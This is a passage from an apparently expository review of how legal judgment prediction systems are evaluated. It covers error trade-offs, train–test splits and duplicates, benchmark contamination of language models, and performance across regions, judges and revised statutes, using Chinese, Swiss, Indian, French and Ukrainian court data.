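Some of OBJECTION's mistakes seem to come from using a small model. It wrongly cleared 404 convicted defendants, 370 of them at the first step. In about 68% of those 370 cases, it reasoned in writing that the conduct was an offence, then gave the opposite answer. A stronger model might avoid many of these errors. But the input is still the account in a finished judgment, whose wording may hint at the outcome, and the acquittals were found by keyword search, so they are not a random sample.

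### The trade-off among 100,000 defendants

Jeong and Lee also ran OBJECTION on the 560 test cases that Zhang and colleagues had built from CAIL2018. Adding the lawyer lowered the false guilty rate from 53.21% to 10.71% but raised the false not-guilty rate from 3.93% to 33.93%. This trade-off looks fair in a test where half of the defendants are innocent, but in a population where most are guilty, the higher false not-guilty rate would apply to a larger share of defendants.

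Assume that 1,000 of 100,000 defendants, or 1%, are innocent. This share is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real one.

| | Innocent people called guilty | Guilty people called not guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Without the lawyer | about 532 | about 3,900 |
| With the lawyer | about 107 | about 33,600 |

The lawyer spares 425 innocent people a guilty prediction but gives about 29,700 more guilty people a not-guilty one, or about 70 for each innocent person. Jeong and Lee begin their paper with the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and they defend the imbalance by arguing that a false conviction is irreversible. By the maxim's own ratio, though, the lawyer clears too many guilty people for each innocent person it spares.

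The answer depends heavily on the assumed share of innocent defendants, p. The lawyer lowers the false guilty rate by about 42.5 points and raises the false not-guilty rate by 30, so:

guilty people cleared per innocent person spared = (0.30 × (1 − p)) / (0.425 × p)

The result is about 6 if 10% of defendants are innocent, 10 if roughly 6.6% are, and about 700 if 0.1% are. The same system could therefore be acceptable by this standard at an early stage, where many suspects are innocent, but unacceptable at a trial that follows strict screening.

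The calculation also assumes that the error rates from rewritten cases would hold for real defendants. With OBJECTION's rates from the Korean judgments, the program would classify about 167 innocent people as guilty and about 31,000 guilty people as not guilty. All these rates come from a model with seven billion parameters, and a better model could reduce both kinds of error together.

### Cases that prosecutors dropped

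Lu and colleagues looked for innocent suspects one stage earlier, in prosecutors' decisions. Their benchmark, PDP-Bench, contains 4,630 real decisions by Chinese prosecutors from January 2014 to March 2026, covering 190 charges. A model reads about the suspect, the procedure so far, and the facts and evidence, then chooses between prosecution and the three grounds for dropping a case. Unlike rewritten cases, this tests whether the evidence is strong enough.

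The researchers ran seven models on PDP-Bench and on 4,000 CAIL2018 cases, where the models predicted the charge. The table gives results for five of the models. The first two columns show macro-F1, and the others show the F1 for each ground for dropping a case.

| Model | CAIL2018 charges | PDP-Bench | Insufficient evidence | No crime or liability | Punishment unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
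| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.837 | 0.722 | 0.828 | 0.556 | 0.584 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.824 | 0.673 | 0.735 | 0.610 | 0.452 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.810 | 0.641 | 0.667 | 0.581 | 0.440 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.784 | 0.606 | 0.721 | 0.351 | 0.424 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.681 | 0.540 | 0.625 | 0.302 | 0.319 |

Every model scored lower on PDP-Bench than on CAIL2018, although PDP-Bench has only four possible answers and CAIL2018 has about 200 charges. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.84 on CAIL2018 and 0.72 on PDP-Bench. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may do better.

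Lu and colleagues give three examples of Gemini recommending prosecution in cases that the prosecutor had dropped. In the first, a county official had certified his nephew's sheep farm for a subsidy it did not qualify for, but the evidence did not prove that he meant to take the money. In the second, a village officer had used false records to obtain 47,550 yuan. Gemini applied the 30,000-yuan threshold for state officials, when he fell under the law on company staff, which set the threshold at 60,000 yuan. In the third, a driver had caused a fatal accident, surrendered, compensated the family and received their forgiveness. Gemini treated these mitigating factors as grounds for a lighter sentence, but the prosecutor waived punishment.

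The driver was guilty, so a wrong prediction in his case is not a false guilty verdict. Macro-F1 on PDP-Bench combines such errors with mistakes about whether a person is innocent in one score. The labels record prosecutors' decisions, not what a court would have found.

Part of the drop from 0.84 to 0.72 may also come from the mix of cases. Most decisions in PDP-Bench are prosecutions, so if even a small share of them are misclassified into a rare category, those errors can outnumber the correct answers there. On a subset of 100 cases with 25 of each kind, Gemini scored 0.780 with the same instructions. The uneven mix is that of published decisions, and prosecutors publish relatively few decisions to drop a case. A system in a prosecutor's office would therefore probably handle a larger share of these than PDP-Bench contains, although Lu and colleagues defend the mix as the one a deployed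 system would face.

Training did not easily solve the problem. LawLLM-7B, a legal model from the DISC-LawLLM project, had an F1 below 0.10 for every ground for dropping a case, and did worse than the general model Lu and colleagues compared it with. They also trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for each correct decision and increased the share of insufficient-evidence cases in the training set to 55%. The model then predicted insufficient evidence far more often, which raised the share of such cases it found in PDP-Bench from 24% to 91% but lowered its precision from 64% to 8%. More than nine in ten of the cases it assigned to that category had a different label.

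## How cases are divided between training and testing

A program can score perfectly on its training cases by memorising them, so researchers divide a dataset and test the program on cases it was not trained on. This division is called a split. The test score estimates how well the program would do on new cases, and it is too high if the test cases resemble the training cases more closely than a court's future cases would.

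### One robbery and three judgments

Suppose three men rob a jewellery shop in January 2014. A district court convicts the man with the knife in September 2014 and the driver in May 2015. The lookout flees to another city, where a court convicts him in 2017. The CAIL2018 filter removed cases with several defendants, but it would keep all three judgments because each has only one. Their fact descriptions include the same shop, date, plan and jewellery value, and all three have the label "robbery".

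| Split | Rule | Where the three judgments might go |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Chance decides for each judgment | Knifeman and lookout in training, driver in testing |
| Chronological | Judgments before 2017 in training, later ones in testing | Knifeman and driver in training, lookout in testing |
| Court-held-out | All judgments of some courts in testing only | Knifeman and driver in training, lookout in testing |
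| Case-group | All judgments about one incident on the same side | All three in training, or all three in testing |

Only the case-group split is certain to keep all the judgments from the robbery on the same side. Under the other three, a program could recognise the shop from an accomplice's case in the training set and repeat the charge from that case. Xiao and colleagues divided CAIL2018 at random and put about 64% of the cases into training. Three related judgments have about a 69% chance (1 − 0.64³ − 0.36³) of being divided between the two sides of such a split.

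The lookout's case could arguably stay in the chronological test, because a court trying him in 2017 could have looked up the two earlier judgments, and a program that uses them is doing something useful. But most defendants have no accomplice whose case is already decided. Researchers could report separate scores for the two situations, since a combined score is misleading for both.

A single split can combine these rules. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) describes a split by start date, with the earliest 80% of cases used for training and the latest 20%, about 20,000 cases, for testing. All documents from a case went into the same set. The researchers also calculated each judge's and law firm's past record only from cases that had ended before the case in question began. A similar split of criminal judgments would also have to link the separate trials of accomplices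 and remove the earlier ones from training if a later one was in the test set.

### Duplicates, appeals and standard wording

The simplest overlap between training and test cases is a judgment that appears in both, perhaps because a court uploaded it again with a small correction. An appeal judgment may also repeat the first court's account of the facts almost word for word. In *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets*, Wen, Luo and Mou (2022) found so much overlap in two popular collections of conversations that a system could use it to reach "fake state-of-the-art performance".

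No count of duplicates in CAIL2018 seems to exist. Xiao and colleagues describe several filtering steps, but removing duplicates is not among them. Exact copies are easy to find by comparing whole texts. For near-copies, a program can cut each text into overlapping runs of a few characters and calculate:

similarity = runs that appear in both texts / all different runs in either text

A person then reads some of the most similar pairs to decide where to set the limit.

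The effect of duplicates on a score depends on how hard the task is. If a share d of the test cases has a copy in training, the overall accuracy is:

accuracy = d × accuracy on copied cases + (1 − d) × accuracy on new cases

Suppose 10% of the test cases have copies in the training set and the program gets all of those right. An overall accuracy of 95% on charges would then mean 94.4% on new cases, but an overall accuracy of 46% on prison terms would mean only 40%. Related cases could also distort the scores on rare charges. A charge with 30 cases, the minimum in CAIL2018, would have about 11 in the test set, and if several of those came from one incident, they could determine the program's score on that charge.

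Finding related cases that are not near-copies takes more information, such as case numbers, courts and dates. The CAIL2018 files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, list each case's charge, law articles, fine, prison term and defendant, but not its case number or court. *Dependency Learning for Legal Judgment Prediction with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2021) notes that cases in such datasets are hard to trace to their original judgments because of how the data was processed. Partly for that reason, the researchers built their own collection of 225,843 judgments. They also chose their test cases at random.

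Unrelated cases can also share standard wording. A court that hears hundreds of drink-driving cases may use the same paragraph each time and change only the name, date and blood alcohol level. Deleting these judgments as duplicates would be a mistake, since they concern different people and the court will keep writing them. But a model can learn to associate a court's phrases with its usual outcomes. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026), for example, examines Dutch data in which every advisory opinion came from a single office, so a model could tell opinions from court decisions by recognising the office.

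To detect boilerplate, researchers can replace names, dates and amounts with blanks and look for groups of texts that become nearly identical. They can also train a second program to predict the court from the facts. If it succeeds easily, the text contains features that identify the court, and testing the main program on cases from courts left out of training will show how much it relies on them.

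### What random splits hide

Researchers in language processing long considered random splits fair, and some recommended them over the fixed splits supplied with a dataset. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, tested that view on seven tasks, none of them legal. They compared scores on random splits with scores on new samples that a user would expect the program to handle, such as headlines from a later year or sentences from other books. To make the tasks comparable, they measured how much of a simple baseline's error each program removed.

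Random splits overstated performance on all seven tasks. A program that detected whether two neighbouring words had been swapped removed 81% of the baseline's error on random splits, but only 45% on the new samples. For sorting news headlines by subject, the figures were 68% and 62%. Random splits could also rank the worse program higher. On random splits, one version of a program for labelling parts of speech scored 0.962 and a simpler version scored 0.952, but on new text they scored 0.927 and 0.930.

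Søgaard and colleagues also tried deliberately hard splits, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones. Models often scored higher even on these splits than on the new samples. They therefore recommended using several independent test sets, and using hard splits only when new samples are unavailable.

The one direct comparison of random and chronological splits for legal text is in *EUROPA* (2024), a dataset for generating keyphrases from judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. The same type of model scored 14.1 F1 points higher on the random split for keyphrases that appear in the judgment, and 11.1 points higher for those that do not. Part of the difference may come from harder test documents in the later period. Generating keyphrases is also very different from choosing a charge, so the 14 points cannot just be subtracted from scores on CAIL2018. Nobody seems to have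 made the same comparison on CAIL2018. Its released files have no judgment dates, but the facts usually mention the date of the offence, which could serve as a rough substitute.

Chronological splits are now common in related work. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026), a benchmark for predicting damages at the European Court of Human Rights, sorts the judgments by date and uses the first 70% for training, the next 10% for choosing between models and the last 20% for testing.

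### Tuning on the test set

Researchers usually train several versions of a program with different settings, score each one and keep the best. If they score the versions on the test set, they choose the winner partly because it happens to suit those cases. Google's *数据集* ("Datasets"), a teaching page for developers, compares this to teaching to the test and recommends using a third part of the data, the validation set, for all such choices. Researchers then use the test set only once, at the end.

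The size of the effect depends on the number of test cases. Suppose 100 versions of a program each have a 22% chance of getting a prison term right, and their errors are independent. On 1,000 test cases, the best of them would score about 25% by luck. Real versions make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but it could still matter because the new system in the balanced CAIL2018 test described earlier led the best conventional classifier by only 1.6 points. With hundreds of thousands of test cases, luck would add a fraction of a point.

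Researchers as a group can tune their methods to a test set even when no single team does. They have published results on the same CAIL2018 files since 2018, and methods that happen to do well on those files are more likely to be published and imitated. Only a test set that nobody has seen fully prevents this.

The competition held with CAIL2018 tested programs in two stages. Zhong and colleagues gave the teams the 1,710,856 training cases and used 217,016 others for testing in the first stage. The organisers collected 35,922 newly published documents for the second stage after the teams had confirmed their final models, so no team could have tuned its program on them. However, a newly published judgment isn't necessarily about a new incident, so some of the defendants may have had accomplices whose cases were in the training set.

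Comparing the two stages would show how much tuning and the older data raised the first-stage scores, but the overview has a results table only for the second stage. Its introduction gives best scores of 90.62, 87.91 and 78.22 for the three tasks without naming the stage. These don't match the table, where the best results on the same scales work out to about 87.0 for articles, 89.9 for charges and 77.7 for prison terms. If the introduction gives first-stage scores and lists charges before articles, both of which are guesses, all three scores fell by less than one point in the second stage, which would be reassuring.

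### Test cases that a language model has already read

Developers train large language models on online text that can include both the judgments and the benchmarks made from them. The files on Hugging Face contain all the competition's test cases and their recorded outcomes. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training text includes test cases. No split of the dataset can prevent this, because the model may already have been trained on both the training and test cases before the researchers began.

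*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a clear case of a model recalling the outcome of a US appeal it was asked to predict. The researchers told it to use only what was known about two weeks before the decision. It gave a probability of exactly zero to an outcome that did not occur, but all five claims in its explanation described the decision itself. After a checking step removed the later information, the probability rose to 0.15. Such recall was less common for legal cases than for the other kinds of prediction in the study, because most legal explanations relied on precedent and earlier steps in the case.

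The risk of memorisation is greatest for well-known cases. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports that models in early experiments had memorised human rights judgments, especially much-discussed ones. An ordinary, little-discussed theft judgment may still appear several times in a model's training data if many copies of a benchmark that includes it are online.

Outsiders usually can't inspect a model's training text, so they have to look for signs of memorisation in its answers. Three methods are in use:

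- Ask the model to pick the original wording of a test item from several rewritten versions. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) did this for a benchmark on tax law, with a correction for models that tend to prefer a particular position in the list.
- Replace the details that identify a case and see whether accuracy falls. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) used a language model to swap the case names and citations in US court opinions for invented ones.
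- Compare accuracy on decisions from before and after the end of the model's training data.

The second method can show whether a model that knows a case relies on that knowledge. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) applied it to a version of GPT-6 that had to choose which of five statements matched the holding of a cited case. Given only the citation, the model was right 41.7% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing, so it knew many of the cases. But it hardly relied on that knowledge, because its accuracy only fell from 73.8% to 73.3% when invented names and citations replaced the real ones in the passages. Chinese criminal judgments often identify the defendant only by a surname such as "Hu", so a test on them would also have to change places, dates and exact sums, and none of these changes could cross a legal threshold.

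Ovcharov used the third method on court decisions from five European countries. The tasks included identifying the type of court, the subject of the case and, for France, the outcome. All nine models were 0.3 to 3.0 points less accurate on decisions from 2025 onwards than on those up to 2023. If memorisation were the cause, the drop should be largest for models whose training ended before 2025. The two models known to have finished training by then dropped 2.4 and 2.1 points, within the range of the others. Ovcharov therefore sees no sign of memorisation, but does not rule it out. Recalling a specific case is also less useful for these tasks than for predicting an exact prison term.

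### New cases for old programs

Testing on judgments that didn't exist when training ended addresses both tuning and contamination. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Precedent-Enhanced Legal Judgment Prediction with LLM and Domain-Model Collaboration*, built such a test set, CJO22, from 1,698 Chinese cases that "occurred after 2022". The language models they used had training data up to September 2021. In their system, PLJP, a conventional classifier proposes three possible answers, a search finds a similar past case for each, and a language model chooses between them. The past cases came only from the training set. This matters because a search that included the test set might find the very case being predicted.

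The table compares accuracy on CJO22 with accuracy on a random tenth of 82,138 cases from CAIL2018. R-Former is a network that also uses links between cases.

| System | Charges, CAIL2018 | Charges, CJO22 | Prison terms, CAIL2018 | Prison terms, CJO22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 87.5% | 74.9% | 34.4% | 27.4% |
| BERT | 89.1% | 80.5% | 40.0% | 36.8% |
| R-Former | 91.5% | 90.7% | 40.7% | 38.6% |
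| PLJP (with BERT) | 95.0% | 94.2% | 48.7% | 43.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, no legal training | 49.7% | 58.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

On the new cases, the CNN's score for predicting charges fell by more than 12 points, while R-Former's and PLJP's fell by less than one. R-Former led the CNN by almost 16 points on these cases, but would have led by only four on a random split.

In *VERDICT*, Liao, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with CJO2025, a set of 8,199 cases decided after 1 January 2025. In their system, several language models draft a decision, check it against statutes and earlier cases, and revise it. TopJudge, LADAN and NeurJudge are older networks trained on CAIL2018.

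| System | Charges, CAIL2018 | Charges, CJO2025 | Prison terms, CAIL2018 | Prison terms, CJO2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopJudge | 81.2% | 72.2% | 35.7% | 36.8% |
| LADAN | 80.9% | 70.2% | 36.1% | 37.9% |
| NeurJudge | 79.0% | 74.3% | 37.4% | 42.9% |
| PLJP | 79.3% | 83.2% | 38.2% | 44.3% |
| VERDICT | 82.4% | 85.8% | 39.8% | 45.7% |
| VERDICT's procedure with an untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 77.6% | 26.1% | 27.1% |

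Liao and colleagues attribute the drop in the older networks' scores to overfitting, meaning that the networks had learned patterns peculiar to the old cases. They present VERDICT's higher score on the newer cases as evidence of robustness. But a program doesn't normally do better just because the cases are newer, so the rise suggests that the new test is easier in some respects.

### Whether the new tests are easier

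Both teams kept only new cases whose labels also occur in their CAIL2018 data. This made the comparison possible, since a classifier can't output a charge absent from its training data. It also removed cases the classifier was certain to get wrong, including any involving newer offences. Neither team's dataset description gives the number removed. If 5% of the collected cases were removed, VERDICT's 85.8% on charges would fall to about 81.5% over all collected cases, assuming it failed on every unfamiliar charge. CJO2025 also has only 73 charges, compared with 115 in the CAIL2018 data used with it.

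The models without legal training help show how much the datasets differ in difficulty, because they had no CAIL2018 patterns to overfit. On charges, GPT-3.5-turbo scored nearly 9 points higher in CJO22 than in CAIL2018, and Qwen scored nearly 10 points higher in CJO2025. Memorisation of the old cases would have produced the opposite results. If the new charges really are that much easier, the older networks' losses are worse than they look. TopJudge, for example, lost 9 points on CJO2025, the same test on which Qwen improved.

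This measure is imperfect because a general model may handle long texts better, and fact descriptions average 462 words in CJO22, against 289 in CAIL2018. A CNN trained on short descriptions, or a BERT model that cuts off long ones, could lose accuracy because of text length alone.

The prison-term results on CJO2025 also suggest that the mix of cases changed. Accuracy rose and macro-F1 fell for all seven systems in the main comparison. TopJudge's accuracy, for example, went from 35.7% to 36.8%, and its macro-F1 from 0.315 to 0.261. One would expect this if more of the new sentences fell into a few common ranges. The sharp fall in the share of judgments that courts publish may have contributed to the change.

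Kang and colleagues made the comparison in reverse, training on their recent cases and testing on both recent cases and the older CAIL2018 cases. Their best macro-F1 on charges was only about 0.03 lower on the old cases. Before training, the same model had scored 0.573 on the recent cases and 0.539 on the old ones, a similar gap, so the old cases may be a little harder. This is mildly encouraging, but a court needs a program that works on cases later than those it was trained on.

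A better design would separate the effect of the cases' age from the effect of their mix. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* includes a procedure for this. It picks the 1,000 later judgments that match the earlier ones as closely as possible on chosen characteristics, and puts the rest in a separate group. If this were done with Chinese criminal cases, the first group could match CAIL2018 in charges, sentence lengths and text length, which would make it easier to attribute a drop in accuracy to time. The second group would include the unfamiliar charges that both teams removed.

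Any such test set also goes out of date. CJO22 was new to GPT-3.5, and CJO2025 was new to the models that Liao and colleagues used. But the model examined in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* has training data up to 31 August 2025, eight months into the period that CJO2025 covers. To test current models, researchers would have to collect newer judgments or record the models' predictions while the cases are still pending.

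## Performance in other courts, under other judges and after the law changes

A court that adopts a prediction program will often use it on cases unlike those in its training set. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. In criminal law, the mix of cases may differ, courts may decide the same facts differently, or the law may have changed.

Suppose researchers train a program on judgments from a port city, where smuggling is common, and a court in a forest district then starts to use it. Illegal logging makes up a tenth of that court's cases but only a handful of the training examples. The program will probably make more mistakes in the forest district than in the port city, even if judges in both places would decide any given case the same way.

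*Equality before the Law* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of courts deciding similar cases differently. In one Chinese region, a thief who took an iPhone worth 4,000 yuan in a snack bar got six months in prison and a 1,000 yuan fine. In another, a thief who took a Samsung phone of the same value from a jacket in a restaurant got nine months and a 4,000 yuan fine. A program that had learned from the first region's sentencing would predict too short a term in the second.

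If a legislature raises the minimum sum for embezzlement from 5,000 to 30,000 yuan, an official who took 20,000 yuan is guilty under the old rule but not under the new one. New laws can also create offences. Ukraine, for example, added articles to its Criminal Code on collaborating with and aiding the aggressor state after the full-scale invasion of 2022 (Ovcharov, 2026, *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*). A classifier trained on earlier judgments cannot output those charges.

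A new mix of cases changes P(x), how often a set of facts x occurs, while local habits and new laws change P(y | x), the share of judges who would choose outcome y on those facts. The errors also differ in seriousness. Sentences of six and nine months for the stolen phone may both be lawful, but convicting the official under the old threshold would be a legal mistake.

A single accuracy score for all courts can hide any of these problems. Suppose 950 of 1,000 test cases come from a city court, where a program is right 92% of the time, and 50 come from a rural court, where it is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is 89.9%. Even if it got every rural case wrong, it would score 87.4%.

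### Swiss appeals from eight regions

The most detailed regional test uses the Swiss appeals dataset. In *An Empirical Study on Cross-X Transfer for Legal Judgment Prediction*, Niklaus, Stürmer and Chalkidis (2022) divided the cases into eight groups, seven by the region of the lower court and one for cases from federal bodies. They trained a separate model on each group and another on all the groups together. Each model was a version of XLM-R, a neural network pre-trained on text in many languages, and predicted whether the appeals court approved or dismissed the request.

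The table shows macro-F1 for three of the regional models and the pooled model. Guessing at random in proportion to how often each outcome occurs would score about 0.50.

| Training cases | Zürich | Lake Geneva region | Ticino | Average of all eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zürich | 0.655 | 0.579 | 0.632 | 0.626 |
| Lake Geneva region | 0.610 | 0.698 | 0.676 | 0.631 |
| Ticino | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.660 | 0.561 |
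| All regions | 0.692 | 0.717 | 0.704 | 0.701 |

The model trained on cases from Ticino, the Italian-speaking south, did only slightly better than guessing in the other regions. But the model trained on pooled cases did better everywhere than the local model, which was trained only on cases from the region being tested. In six of the eight groups, a model trained on just one other region also beat the local model. For example, the Lake Geneva model beat the Ticino model on Ticino cases.

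This is good evidence that cases from elsewhere can help, probably mainly because they add more data. The Ticino model had about 6,900 training documents, including machine translations, and the pooled model had 180,000. Niklaus and colleagues also think the larger volume and the variety of languages mattered more than regional diversity.

The regions differ in language and in the appeals they send, but the Federal Supreme Court decided every one of these cases. The results therefore do not show how well a model trained on one court's decisions would predict another court's.

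A model trained only on French and Italian cases scored 0.584 on German cases, compared with 0.682 for the same network trained on German cases. On Italian cases, however, training on about 57,000 German and French cases gave a higher score (0.681) than training on the roughly 3,000 available Italian cases (0.659). A court with few published judgments in its own language may therefore do better with a program trained on cases in other languages than with one trained only on its own.

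Training on cases from other areas of law improved predictions in every area except criminal appeals. A model trained only on criminal cases scored 0.845 on criminal cases, and the same network trained on all areas scored 0.844. A model trained on civil cases scored 0.455 on criminal ones. The model trained on all areas averaged 0.700 across the four areas, which is a poor guide to its score on criminal law (0.844) or public law (0.580).

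The researchers also translated about 30,000 Indian Supreme Court cases into the three Swiss languages. A model trained only on these cases scored 0.493 on Swiss appeals, about the same as guessing. Adding the Indian cases to the translated Swiss training set raised the score from 0.713 to 0.720, a gain that could be due to chance.

### Bail decisions in unfamiliar Indian districts

The clearest test on criminal matters used the Hindi bail cases. For *HLDC*, Kapoor, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) collected documents from district courts in all 71 districts of Uttar Pradesh, India, for cases filed between May 2019 and May 2021. After cleaning the data, they had 176,849 bail decisions. The programs used the facts and both sides' arguments to predict whether the judge would grant bail.

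The researchers divided the decisions in two ways. In one, every district supplied both training and test cases. In the other, they trained the programs on 44 districts, tuned them on 10 and tested them on the remaining 17. Both training sets had about 124,000 cases, so the amount of training data cannot explain a drop in accuracy.

The table gives results for five of the eight systems. IndicBERT is a version of BERT pre-trained on Indian languages. The first row is calculated from the share of applications that judges granted.

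| System | Accuracy, familiar districts | Accuracy, unseen districts |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "granted" | 62% | 64% |
| IndicBERT, last 512 word pieces | 78% | 62% |
| IndicBERT, first 512 word pieces | 73% | 65% |
| Document vectors with a simple classifier | 79% | 72% |
| IndicBERT, sentences selected by word weights | 82% | 76% |
| Multi-task network | 80% | 78% |

In familiar districts, the version of IndicBERT that was given the end of each text scored 16 points higher than always answering "granted", but in unseen districts it scored two points lower. Nearly everything useful it had learned must have been specific to the familiar districts. The multi-task network, which was also trained to pick out sentences resembling the judge's summary, scored only two points lower in unseen districts than in familiar ones. A court choosing between these two systems by their scores in familiar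 districts would pick IndicBERT, which did worse in unseen ones.

Kapoor and colleagues suggest dialect as the cause. Three of the 71 districts account for 81.5% of the uses of one word for punishment, and six eastern districts for 63.8% of the uses of another word. Judges' habits and the mix of offences may also differ between districts, and the experiment does not separate these causes. The researchers chose the districts at random, but only once, and report a single average for the 17 test districts, so accuracy in the worst of them could be well below the figures in the table.

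Later reports on Indian bail cases give higher scores or use more courts, but they do not answer the same question. Exploration Lab's page on the same dataset, *Bail Prediction (BAIL)*, gives an F1 of 81% for its baseline, but its table shows that score only for familiar districts. *Convolutional Neural Networks can achieve binary bail judgement classification* (Barman, Roy and colleagues, 2024) reports 93% accuracy, but on data from only 20 districts of the state.

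*IBPS* (Srivastava, Raj and colleagues, 2025) used 150,430 bail judgments from five Indian High Courts and reports that its system generalised well to 100 cases annotated by legal experts. Those cases came from the same five courts, so the result does not show how well the system would perform in other courts.

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) reports a similar problem with models that predict reoffending. The researchers trained models on data from either Kentucky or Broward County, Florida, and tested them on data from the other. They concluded that, across twelve prediction tasks, the models did not generalise between the states.

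### Prison terms in seven Chinese regions

China has a single criminal code, so in theory the same theft should lead to a similar sentence everywhere. To test this, Wang and colleagues matched CAIL2018 cases with the official website to find out where courts had decided them. They trained a separate model on cases from each of seven unnamed provincial-level regions, then used all seven models to predict prison terms for the same test cases.

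To measure disagreement, they put each prediction on a common scale:

standardised prediction = (predicted term − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average real sentence in the test group and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely those sentences vary. The disagreement on a case is the standard deviation of the seven standardised predictions, and the coefficient is the average disagreement over all test cases. If real theft sentences had a standard deviation of ten months, a coefficient of 0.376 would mean that the seven predictions for a typical theft had a standard deviation of about 3.8 months.

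Models can make different predictions just because they were trained on different cases, even if courts everywhere behave alike. To check for this, the researchers randomly divided one region's cases into seven groups and repeated the experiment.

| Offence | Within one region | Between seven regions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking quarrels | 0.145 | 0.698 | 4.8 |
| Traffic offence | 0.127 | 0.553 | 4.4 |
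| Drug trafficking | 0.304 | 0.487 | 1.6 |
| Theft | 0.262 | 0.376 | 1.4 |
| Fraud | 0.371 | 0.457 | 1.2 |

For fraud, most of the disagreement also appeared within a single region, but for traffic offences the disagreement was more than four times as large between regions as within one. The regional coefficients hardly changed between 2013–2015 and 2016–2018, so the regional differences do not appear to be specific to one year's cases.

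These differences may not all be due to judges, however. Differences in the mix of cases can also make the models disagree, because a model trained on a region whose courts mostly see small thefts has little basis for predicting the sentence for a large one. Wang and colleagues do not determine the causes, but mention economic conditions and public opinion among the possible ones.

The coefficient also measures how much models disagree with each other, not how often a model from one region would be wrong in another. No study seems to have measured that error rate directly on Chinese criminal cases. Wang and colleagues chose prison terms because they expected charges to vary less, noting that courts would rarely treat a clear theft as fraud. A model that predicts charges may therefore work better in a new region than one that predicts prison terms.

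### Models of single judges

Judges in the same courthouse can also differ, which limits how accurately a program can predict a case without knowing who will decide it. Zambrano tested whether a model of one judge's decisions also predicts another's, using 18,937 French appeal rulings from 2007 to 2017 on where a child should live after the parents separate. A language model extracted facts from each judgment, and conventional classifiers used them to predict whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both.

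The best single-judge model reached an F1 of 92.85%, while the general model reached 82.63%, although it was trained on 20 to 100 times as many rulings. When Zambrano tested the single-judge models on other judges' decisions, the patterns did not hold. A model fitted closely to one judge could therefore become less useful once that judge retires.

The 92.85% is the highest result and isn't typical. Children in the dataset went to live with their mothers in 67.3% of rulings. A judge who almost always chose the mother would be easy to predict, because a model would only need to learn that simple difference from other judges.

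These are civil cases, and Zambrano chose child custody because French law gives judges a lot of freedom. The Civil Code lists factors such as the child's wishes and violence between the parents, but does not assign them weights. Criminal codes define offences far more tightly, so the judge probably affects the charge much less. Sentencing is more like custody because judges must weigh aggravating and mitigating factors within a wide legal range.

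The French result seems to contradict the Swiss one, where pooled training beat local training. A likely explanation is that all the Swiss appeals went to the same court, so cases from other regions were further examples of that court's decisions. The French rulings came from many judges, and adding another judge's rulings may have taught the model preferences that the first judge didn't share.

### How programs respond to a revised statute

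Researchers cannot easily test a program on a new criminal law, because at first there are no judgments under it. Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LawShift*, avoided this problem by writing the revisions themselves. They divided each article of law into six parts:

- the person who can commit the offence
- the act
- its object
- the objective conditions, such as the place or the amount
- the subjective conditions, such as intent
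- the punishment

A revision could widen or narrow one of these parts, add or remove a condition, or change the punishment. Combining the parts with the changes gave 31 types of revision.

Each test specifies whether a program's answer should change when the law is revised, so the researchers do not need a real judgment to check it. Suppose a revision lowers the minimum age for an offence from 16 to 14. The answer for a 15-year-old defendant should change from not guilty to guilty, while the answer for a 30-year-old should stay the same. A program passes if it gives the answer the revised law requires.

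Han and colleagues tested five systems, including neural networks, pre-trained language models and large language models. The systems were reliable when a revision to the law should have left the outcome the same, but did much worse when it required a new outcome. Large language models adapted better than the others only when the revision changed the punishment.

The good results on unchanged outcomes are weak evidence that a system applied the new law, because a program that ignored the revision would also pass those tests whenever its original answer was right. The new text's effect can be tested only on cases where the answer has to change, and the systems mostly failed those. A system that fails in this way could predict a guilty verdict for conduct that is no longer a crime.

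All five systems also did better when a change was stated explicitly than when it was expressed indirectly. The researchers suspect that the systems match keywords instead of processing the meaning of the text. In the age example, a system might detect the number 14 but not a phrase such as "pupils in their second year of secondary school". Newer language models may handle such wording better.

A conventional classifier receives only the facts of a case and learns the law implicitly from past judgments, so it must be retrained when an article is revised. A language model can at least receive the revised article along with the facts.

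### Ukrainian decisions before and during the war

Ovcharov studied a real change in the law and the courts, using about 428,000 Ukrainian decisions in civil and commercial cases, not criminal ones. The decisions come from three periods: before the war (2008–2013), from the annexation of Crimea to 2021, and since the full-scale invasion of 2022. A network predicted from the facts section whether the court granted, partly granted or dismissed the claim.

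Ovcharov trained four versions of XLM-R on each period and tested them on all three. The "legal" versions were also pre-trained on a large collection of legal texts. The table shows macro-F1 for the first and last periods.

| Network | Trained and tested on pre-war cases | Trained on pre-war, tested on wartime cases | Trained and tested on wartime cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Base | 0.672 | 0.469 | 0.603 |
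| XLM-R Large | 0.682 | 0.410 | 0.591 |
| Legal XLM-R Base | 0.491 | 0.379 | 0.563 |
| Legal XLM-R Large | 0.542 | 0.420 | 0.562 |

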